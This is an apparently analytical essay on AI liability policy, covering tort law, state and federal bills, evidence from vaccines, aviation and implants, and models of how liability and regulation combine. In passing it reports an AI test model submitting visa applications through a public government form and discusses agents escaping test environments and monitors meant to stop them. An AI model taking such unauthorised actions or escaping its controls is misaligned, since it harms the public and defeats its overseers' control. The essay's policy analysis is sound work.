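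Tort law varies between states. Suppose an AI agent mismanages a heating system and causes $10,000 of damage, and a jury finds the homeowner half to blame for ignoring a warning. According to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), she would recover $5,000 in 35 states and nothing in 14 others and the District of Columbia. But the same differences apply to cars and ladders, whose makers still sell in every state.

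Schruers's group estimates that overriding the states' varying AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and it covers state AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the cost of liability.

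The argument about small companies is strongest for legal fees. A startup that spends $3 million to win a lawsuit may lose a year's funding, while the same expense would barely affect Google. The argument is weaker for damages, because bankruptcy limits what a small company can pay. A law can also exempt small companies, as the ARCH Act does by covering only developers of very large models.

Liability could also help foreign rivals, but the advantage is limited because a Chinese company that sells a model to Americans is generally subject to the same tort law when the model injures someone in the United States. Collecting damages from the company is difficult, however, especially if it only publishes its model's weights and owns nothing in the country. Some foreign competitors can therefore escape a cost that American developers face.

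### Whether it is too early

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that relying heavily on tort law is premature while the technology is poorly understood and norms are still forming. Judges without technical training could shape AI in ways nobody intended, and states may lack the experts to enforce their own laws. The article cites, for example, a Rhode Island bill that would make developers pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had taken considerable care. It recommends that Congress set clear national rules instead.

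A court might decide early on that reasonable care requires a particular filter, and developers might keep paying for it after better methods make it useless. But negligence law adapts to new practices more easily than most statutes do, because each court asks what was reasonable when the defendant acted.

If lawmakers wait to impose liability, victims bear the harm in the meantime. A law that protects developers would also set a rule early. Haykel accepts that the science of making AI reliable is immature, but he asks whether it is wise to shield developers who can't yet ensure that their products won't cause harm.

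### Evidence from other industries

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared American manufacturers' liability costs in the early 1980s with their research spending and new products. Liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent at the average level of liability costs, but it reduced innovation at very high levels. A likely explanation is that companies facing moderate costs redesign their products, while those facing very high costs withdraw them.

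The study compared companies instead of following a change in the law, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result. For AI, the study suggests treating ordinary injuries and catastrophes separately. Twelve $10 million lawsuits would cost $120 million, which a leading developer could easily pay. Liability for a $1 trillion catastrophe is far outside the range that Viscusi and Moore studied.

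The best evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from medical implants. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for many permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patents fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices.

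AI has similar supply chains. A cloud provider that earns a few hundred dollars from a medical startup might drop the startup if a patient could sue the provider for millions. The comparison works less well for model developers, who design their models' behaviour and can make it safer. Congress protected suppliers of implant materials in 1998 but left the implants' makers liable. That precedent supports exempting cloud providers, as the ARCH Act does, while leaving AI developers liable.

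Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017). When American states limited how much patients could win from doctors and hospitals, medical device patents fell by about 14 percent on average. Doctors who expect fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that must pay for an AI system's errors has a reason to buy a more reliable one, which rewards developers for inventing it.

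The General Aviation Revitalization Act (1994) is a popular example of a successful limit on liability. American manufacturers' shipments of small aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to about 900 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over old planes. The Act barred most claims against a manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna started making small piston planes again, and industry shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. Economic growth probably explains some of this recovery, and shipments were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level.

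Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that a plane became less likely to crash once the Act exempted its manufacturer from liability, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Users of AI may also become more careful if they can't sue, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks has no chance to take more care. The Act still left manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, much longer than developers keep a language model in use.

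Vaccines offer the strongest case for limiting liability. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court said that lawsuits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the vaccine's three American manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

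Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986). People injured by a covered vaccine now claim first from a public fund and don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The fund has awarded more than $5 billion. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The Act also limits later lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz* that the Act bars claims over a vaccine's design.

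Amy Finkelstein found in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) that this Act and two policies that increased demand for vaccines were followed by 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases. Her estimate combines the three policies, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the protection from lawsuits.

Vaccines and AI both benefit people who never use them. But regulators examine a vaccine before anyone sells it, its serious side effects are usually rare and well studied, and a compensation fund pays victims. None of this is true of AI. Lawsuits also haven't driven most AI suppliers out of the market, as they did with vaccine makers, although Character.AI's bankruptcy may be a partial example.

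### Immunity, safe harbours and preemption

Lawmakers can limit liability in several ways. An immunity protects a group of defendants from a type of claim, often with exceptions for serious misconduct. A safe harbour protects only defendants who meet stated conditions, such as passing an audit.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. If Congress replaces a state claim with a federal one, the victim may be no worse off. If it doesn't, preemption has the same effect as an immunity.

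### The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have given AI developers a safe harbour from liability for the worst accidents. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI testified in support of it that spring. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

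It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would have been liable for such harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising its test results. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and monitoring after release, as well as which test results would count as dangerous and its reasons for reassessing a model. A high-level summary was enough,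 and the developer could remove trade secrets.

The ARCH Act would increase liability at almost the same threshold at which SB 3444 would have removed it. In the earlier example, an agent damages machines at thousands of factories. If it did so by breaking into their computers, and its developer was careless but not reckless, the developer could owe all of the damage at $990 million but nothing under SB 3444 at $1.01 billion. If the accident had a 1 percent chance of happening, a safeguard that limited the damage to $990 million would raise the developer's expected liability from zero to $9.9 million. SB 3444 would therefore have given the developer a financial reason to let the accident grow, which no lawmaker should want.

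Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI argued that inconsistent state rules create friction without making people much safer, according to PPC Land (2026). This supports consistent safety rules across states, but it isn't a reason for victims to lose their claims. OpenAI also told CBS News that it wanted penalties like those in California and New York. Those penalties are paid to the state and don't compensate victims.

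According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that SB 3261 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

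Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which also opposed SB 3444, said that 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. An opponent's poll is weak evidence, but even Cunningham expected the final bill to drop the sweeping protection.

SB 3444 did not become law. As of April, its last listed action was a move to a committee on AI and social media on February 18 (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The legislature passed SB 315 in May instead. That law requires annual outside audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

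### Whether a published plan should earn protection

A published plan protects people only if it commits the developer to useful precautions. In the earlier model, the developer would do $40 million of testing under negligence, because skipping it would mean $60 million in expected damages. Under SB 3444, the same developer could publish a plan for $2 million of basic checks, carry them out and owe nothing for critical harm. The bill required a description of the tests but set no minimum standard for them.

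The exception for recklessness would have covered some of the worst plans. A court might find the developer reckless if it knew that its checks were almost useless. But the victims would have to prove what the developer knew, which would give the developer another reason to avoid thorough tests.

SB 3444 had other gaps. The developer had to follow its protocol only before release, so it could promise to monitor the model afterwards and then fail to do so. It also didn't need a new protocol or report for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

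A developer with a similar safety protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by certain European safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The European requirements were more demanding, but the bill required a developer only to agree to them, not to comply with them. Nor did the models have to pass the agency's evaluation.

Negligence law can discourage companies from publishing detailed plans, as supporters of safe harbours argue. A smaller reward than a safe harbour could address this. If an independent auditor found that a plan met a demanding standard and that the developer followed it, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise.

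Haykel suggests a presumption in the other direction. If a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practices, the developer would have to prove that it had complied with the applicable standards or, where none existed, that it had used reasonable safeguards. Together, the two presumptions would reward good precautions without leaving victims of careless developers uncompensated.

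### Protection for disclosure or outside certification

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their AI systems. Haykel explains that the developer would have to publish and maintain documentation of the system's training data, limits, known failures and safeguards. The professional would be responsible for mistakes, and the developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently.

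This is more defensible than SB 3444 because a trained person decides whether to act on the model's output. Suppose one system misses 4 percent of one type of tumour and another misses 1 percent. Both developers would get the same protection for disclosing their error rates, but doctors who might have to pay for a missed tumour have a reason to choose the better system. Evidence from malpractice law suggests that this pressure also encourages innovation.

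But an injured patient could be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer. A doctor who reasonably relied on the system wasn't negligent, and the RISE Act would protect the developer. A doctor also can't discover a fault that the developer has missed. Congress could solve this by leaving the developer liable when the professional used the system properly. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

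Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers that passed their audits. A certified developer could use the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The certifying organisations could withdraw certificates, and the attorney general could withdraw an organisation's approval.

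An outside audit is a much better condition for limiting liability than a plan that a company writes and checks itself. Haykel's main concern is that the certifiers would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. He also doubts that the attorney general would have the expertise to notice this leniency, and warns that a rigorous audit could become outdated within weeks or months.

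*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests how to reduce the first problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI certification scheme could use the same rules, though measuring a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is much harder than measuring a factory's pollution.

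### Federal bills and state claims

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would limit state law without giving developers general immunity. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

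The bill doesn't mention tort law, but it preserves "generally applicable" laws that don't target AI developers. Ordinary negligence and product liability fit that description, so suits like the Raines' should survive. The ARCH Act does target AI developers, but it makes them pay damages instead of regulating disclosure, audits or reporting, so it would probably survive too. Victims could no longer use violations of the displaced state safety laws as evidence of negligence, though they might cite violations of the new federal rules instead.

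Developers could still argue that the bill blocks some claims, such as those for failing to warn the public about a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act uses the word "requirement", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a federal law on medical devices included duties under state tort law. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, another proposal, which would have stopped states from "regulating" certain automated systems, would have left even victims of catastrophes with no claim against developers. The FRONTIER Act's exception for general laws makes that outcome unlikely, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming tort claims in the exception.

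Even a federal law that expressly preserves state common-law claims might not protect all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. It did so even though the law behind those rules said that complying with them didn't remove liability under state common law. A federal AI regulator that deliberately left developers a choice of safeguards could create a similar conflict.

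The FRONTIER Act gives near-complete immunity to one group, the federally licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a small auditor couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe. But with it, lawsuits would give assessors little reason to be careful. The government could revoke an assessor's licence instead, and victims could still sue the developer.

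On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the preemption clause that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her office has not yet released the full text. ARI had criticised the July version because its limits on states had no end date.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, best known as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would add to developers' liability. The federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The grounds closely follow those in the AI LEAD Act. The draft would also require foreign developers to register an agent in the United States,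 which would make it easier to sue them but not necessarily to collect damages.

Blackburn's draft is less clear about state law. Barnes & Thornburg quotes a clause that preserves generally applicable law, including "a body of common law", so ordinary tort claims would continue alongside the new federal ones. But according to National Law Review, an earlier outline of the bill would have displaced state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the final text did the same, developers could argue that the federal law displaced a state version of the ARCH Act.

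| State claim | FRONTIER Act, July version | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence or product liability | Should survive | Should survive, with new federal claims added |
| Strict liability under a state ARCH Act | Probably survives | Uncertain |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Blackburn's draft is unlikely to advance in its current form, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

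## How funding, liability and regulation work together

When lawmakers debate limiting liability, they are also deciding how much to rely on regulation. Under liability, a developer chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm if they fail, whereas regulation lets a government require precautions and punish developers that skip them, even if nobody is hurt.

### Shavell's four considerations

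Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two by asking four questions:

- Who knows more about the risk, the company or the government?
- Could the company pay for all the harm it might cause?
- Would its victims sue?
- How much does each system cost to run?

Liability works better than regulation when the company knows more than the regulator, and it usually costs less to run because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay damages or might never be sued.

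Developers know far more about their models than governments do, which favours liability over regulation. But even developers often can't predict what a new model will do. A government can also narrow the gap, and write better rules, by paying for skilled testers like those at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The largest developers could pay for most accidents but not for the worst catastrophes. Ramakrishnan describes a further danger that begins after an accident. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion faces $30 billion of claims, so its owners expect to lose everything. A rushed new release has a 10 percent chance of earning $15 billion and a 90 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. Society would lose $3 billion on average. The owners would still want to try it, since success would leave them with $5 billion and failure would cost them nothing more. The threat of further damages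 wouldn't deter them, but a regulator could forbid the release.

Many victims will never sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Hugging Face knew a great deal about what had happened to it and still hasn't sued.

Frontier AI differs most from Shavell's general pattern in the cost of regulation. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government could examine each closely. If that cost $10 million a year per developer, examining ten developers would cost $100 million a year, about ten times the 2026 budget of CAISI, the American testing body. Inspecting the many thousands of companies that build products on those models would cost far more, so liability suits them better.

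These answers support using liability for ordinary injuries that victims can trace to a company able to pay, and regulating frontier developers to prevent catastrophes and harms that nobody would sue over.

### Whether liability should come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues reached a similar view in May 2024. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they see tort law as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate and to support the rules afterwards. They think tort law has some advantages, because judges can examine an accident after it happens instead of having to predict it, and companies would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece, with other policies filling its gaps.

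They disagree partly about who can find the right precautions. Weil argues that regulators can require practices that already work but can't easily make companies look for better ones, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe. He also expects rules to add little, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would probably follow any rule that was clearly worth its cost. But developers don't expect to pay that much. Weil would use punitive damages after near misses to deter catastrophes, and the Constitution probably limits those damages to a small fraction of the amount his proposal needs. Until developers expect to pay for all the harm, a rule requiring an obviously worthwhile test isn't redundant.

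Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that tort law develops too slowly, since cases can take years and most settle without a ruling. Weil answers that a legislature can announce the liability rule beforehand. That would work, but it gives up an advantage of tort law, which already applies without new legislation.

They also worry that liability leaves the decision to release a model with whichever companies are most confident. Suppose five developers have built models that would each earn $80 million and cause $100 million of expected harm. Nobody knows the true harm figure, and the companies estimate it at $60 million, $75 million, $100 million, $125 million and $140 million. The estimates are right on average, but the two most optimistic companies will release models that do more harm than good. Weil would require insurance, so that a more cautious company also has to judge the risk.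 But a developer will buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, so the same problem could arise among insurers.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability will not cover every harm, and gives the example of a developer that publishes details of how it trained a strong model. Its rivals catch up, and the leading companies take less care as they hurry to stay ahead. The publication contributed to any harm that follows, but no court could reasonably make the first developer pay for it. Election interference is also unlikely to lead to a successful claim, because it harms a whole society without injuring any particular person in a way that courts compensate.

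Strong liability in one country might push AI development into others, a weakness shared by most domestic regulation. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he admits it may not be feasible. Liability also has little influence on governments, which often have legal immunity and care more about politics than damages. It would therefore be much less effective if a government took over the leading AI companies.

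Ramakrishnan has moved further from Weil since 2024. That September, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, and that governments should build on tort law instead. In 2026 he writes that those capabilities are now emerging and that liability is becoming untenable as the main safeguard. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent examiners check that they do. He has the better argument on catastrophes, where liability is weakest. Weil's point about undiscovered precautions is still a good reason to keep liability once regulation is in place.

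### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration shares Weil's enthusiasm for liability but has not adopted his proposals for strengthening it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He urged Congress to refuse the exemption that he said AI companies were seeking. OpenAI had supported one in Illinois, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked instead for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety while the industry worked on voluntary standards.

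Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said developers would be liable if problems arose and new regulation wasn't needed. He called the campaign for regulation "fear-mongering". Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes a post in which he told OpenAI and Anthropic that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He concluded that they had good business reasons to slow down voluntarily. Their exposure is less certain than he suggested, because courts haven't settled whether a model is a product, and American product law usually excludes purely financial losses, which make up much of the harm from cyberattacks.

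The White House has since asked developers for more than existing liability law clearly requires. On October 9, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned them to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August, and another in May. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force called reporting a national security duty, but nobody had explained how the government would check compliance or punish a company that refused. The leading developers had already signed a White House accord promising internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

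A duty to report incidents is a safety rule, although the administration prefers to talk about liability. The duty is sensible because victims can't sue over accidents they don't know about.

According to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough for the administration's plan, because current cybersecurity and product liability laws may not let the federal government hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Few precedents show who must pay or how careful a developer has to be. The hacking cases support these doubts, since the federal hacking law requires proof of intent.

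In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. He is right to object, because the two are compatible in most dangerous industries. But he goes too far in calling liability pointless without the right regulation, because the families suing OpenAI are relying mostly on much older law.

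Some senators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their September draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also override state AI laws. The duty would help victims most if they could rely on it in their own lawsuits. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

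### What state safety laws give the courts

State laws may matter sooner. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's law will require annual audits from 2028. A dated report could show when a developer learned of a danger, which matters if a similar incident happens later. An audit could give victims an account of the developer's precautions that the developer didn't write.

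The wording of these laws could also help victims prove that a harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan quotes California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer that is legally required to plan for such behaviour will struggle to convince a court that nobody could have expected it.

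California has since gone further. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that even voluntary standards can influence a negligence case. But they have to be specific to be useful, because a jury can't tell whether a company kept a promise of "appropriate testing".

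### What public research gives the courts

Courts can expect a company to take only precautions that exist, like the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Public research can make new precautions available and show how well they work. Suppose a government institute publishes a test that costs $2 million and catches 60 percent of the flaws that let agents escape. If escapes would otherwise cause $10 million of expected harm, the test prevents $6 million, and a developer that skips it is negligent by Hand's formula. Without the institute's figures, each side's experts would have to guess how well the test works.

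Developers have less reason than a public funder to publish such figures, because courts might then expect developers to take the precaution.

Weil has encouraged technical researchers to work on better estimates of risk because juries would need them to set near-miss damages. Insurers also need them to set premiums, and regulators need them to decide which tests to require. Research on how often models attempt dangerous actions, and how often safeguards stop them, would therefore be valuable even if no court awarded the damages Weil wants.

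Public money could also pay for expert witnesses who are independent of AI developers. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the organisations that test models were founded, and are largely staffed, by former employees of the leading developers. Some of these people may still own shares in the developers, and the organisations depend on the developers for access to models. The need for experts without these ties is a reason to keep some public research separate from schemes like the Alignment Project, where developers provide part of the money.

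Liability, for its part, gives developers a reason to adopt what public researchers find and to do some research of their own.

### Research that companies may avoid

Liability can also discourage a company from studying its own products. Ramakrishnan cites 1990s research on toxic substances, including Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims must prove that a chemical caused their illness, so a manufacturer that never tests it may leave them without the evidence they need.

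For example, in the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed his laboratory in 1984, and he later testified that a manager had told him the results could hurt the company in litigation. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told the Senate that company lawyers had interfered with studies of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this.

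These cases don't show how common the problem is. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability increased manufacturers' research spending, so liability's overall effect on research may be positive. But companies might do more research to improve their products while avoiding research that looks for hidden dangers. Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to have weaker reasons to look for them than makers of cars or chemicals, whose regulators can demand tests and disclosure.

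Suppose a model already in use has a 25 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $40 million of harm. A $500,000 test would find the flaw in time to prevent half of the harm. If the developer doesn't test, victims can prove their claims for only 20 percent of the harm. If it does, its own report lets them prove their claims for 80 percent of the harm that remains. Lawmakers could keep the report out of court, or they could let victims use the developer's failure to test as evidence, so that they again recover 80 percent. In millions of dollars, on average:

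| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't test | Developer's cost if it tests | Does it test? | Harm left without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 2.0 | 4.5 | No | 8 |
| Victims can't use the test report | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes | 4 |
| Failure to test counts against the developer | 8.0 | 4.5 | Yes | 1 |

The test would prevent $5 million of harm on average, which is ten times its cost. But without a special rule, it would more than double what the developer expects to pay.

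An evidentiary privilege is a rule that keeps certain records out of court. Since 2005, American law has protected reports on medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. Another federal law prevents people who sue over a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause. Both laws leave important facts available, including patients' medical records and the investigators' factual findings. An AI privilege could similarly protect the analysis a developer sends to a regulator, while letting victims see the logs of what its model did. But a privilege for everything a company calls safety research would make it easy to hide evidence.

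In the example, victims are better off when a failure to test counts against the developer, and several proposals take this approach. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document their risks, and treating such an investigation as evidence of care, which would reward companies for investigating. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages against a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harm, or that doesn't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired investigators could have to pay personally.

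Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can solve the problem completely, because evidence of harm will always be expensive for a company that may have to pay for that harm. Lawmakers and courts would also need to know which tests to expect from developers. Publicly funded researchers could keep a list of those tests up to date, and government testers could look for dangers that a developer would rather not find.

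### One safety method under each policy

Suppose researchers could invent a monitor that stops agents from escaping their test environments. Inventing it would cost $300 million. Each of four developers would then have to spend $50 million to adopt it, and each adoption would prevent $200 million of expected harm to outsiders. Three of the developers are large and, under liability, expect to pay for half of the harm they cause. The fourth is a startup that could easily go bankrupt, so it expects to pay for only a tenth.

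One of the four large developers has an unusually dangerous model. A stronger version of the monitor would cost that developer another $40 million and prevent another $100 million of harm. The other three would gain nothing from the stronger version. A regulator can't tell which developer needs it, so once someone has invented the basic monitor, the regulator requires only the basic one.

| Policy | Does anyone invent the monitor? | Developers that adopt it | Does the most dangerous model get the stronger version? | Gain to society, in millions of dollars |
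|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, regulation or both, without public funding | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Public funding alone | Yes | 0 | No | −300 |
| Funding and liability | Yes | 3 | Yes | 210 |
| Funding and regulation | Yes | 4 | No | 300 |
| All three | Yes | 4 | Yes | 360 |

Without public funding, the three large developers wouldn't invent the monitor even if they shared the $300 million cost, because using it would save them only $160 million in total after adoption costs. If the government funded the monitor but did nothing else, nobody would have a financial reason to use it.

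With liability added, the large developers adopt the safety measure. The startup would have to spend $50 million to avoid only $20 million in damages, so it will adopt the measure only if a rule requires it. The regulator can't identify the most dangerous model, but liability leads that model's developer to buy the stronger version, because spending another $40 million saves it $50 million in damages. If the regulator required the stronger version from everyone, the other three developers would waste $120 million, and society's gain would fall to $240 million.

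Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reaches the same conclusion about liability and regulation in general. Using both is usually better than relying on either alone, because regulators don't know each company's risk, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.
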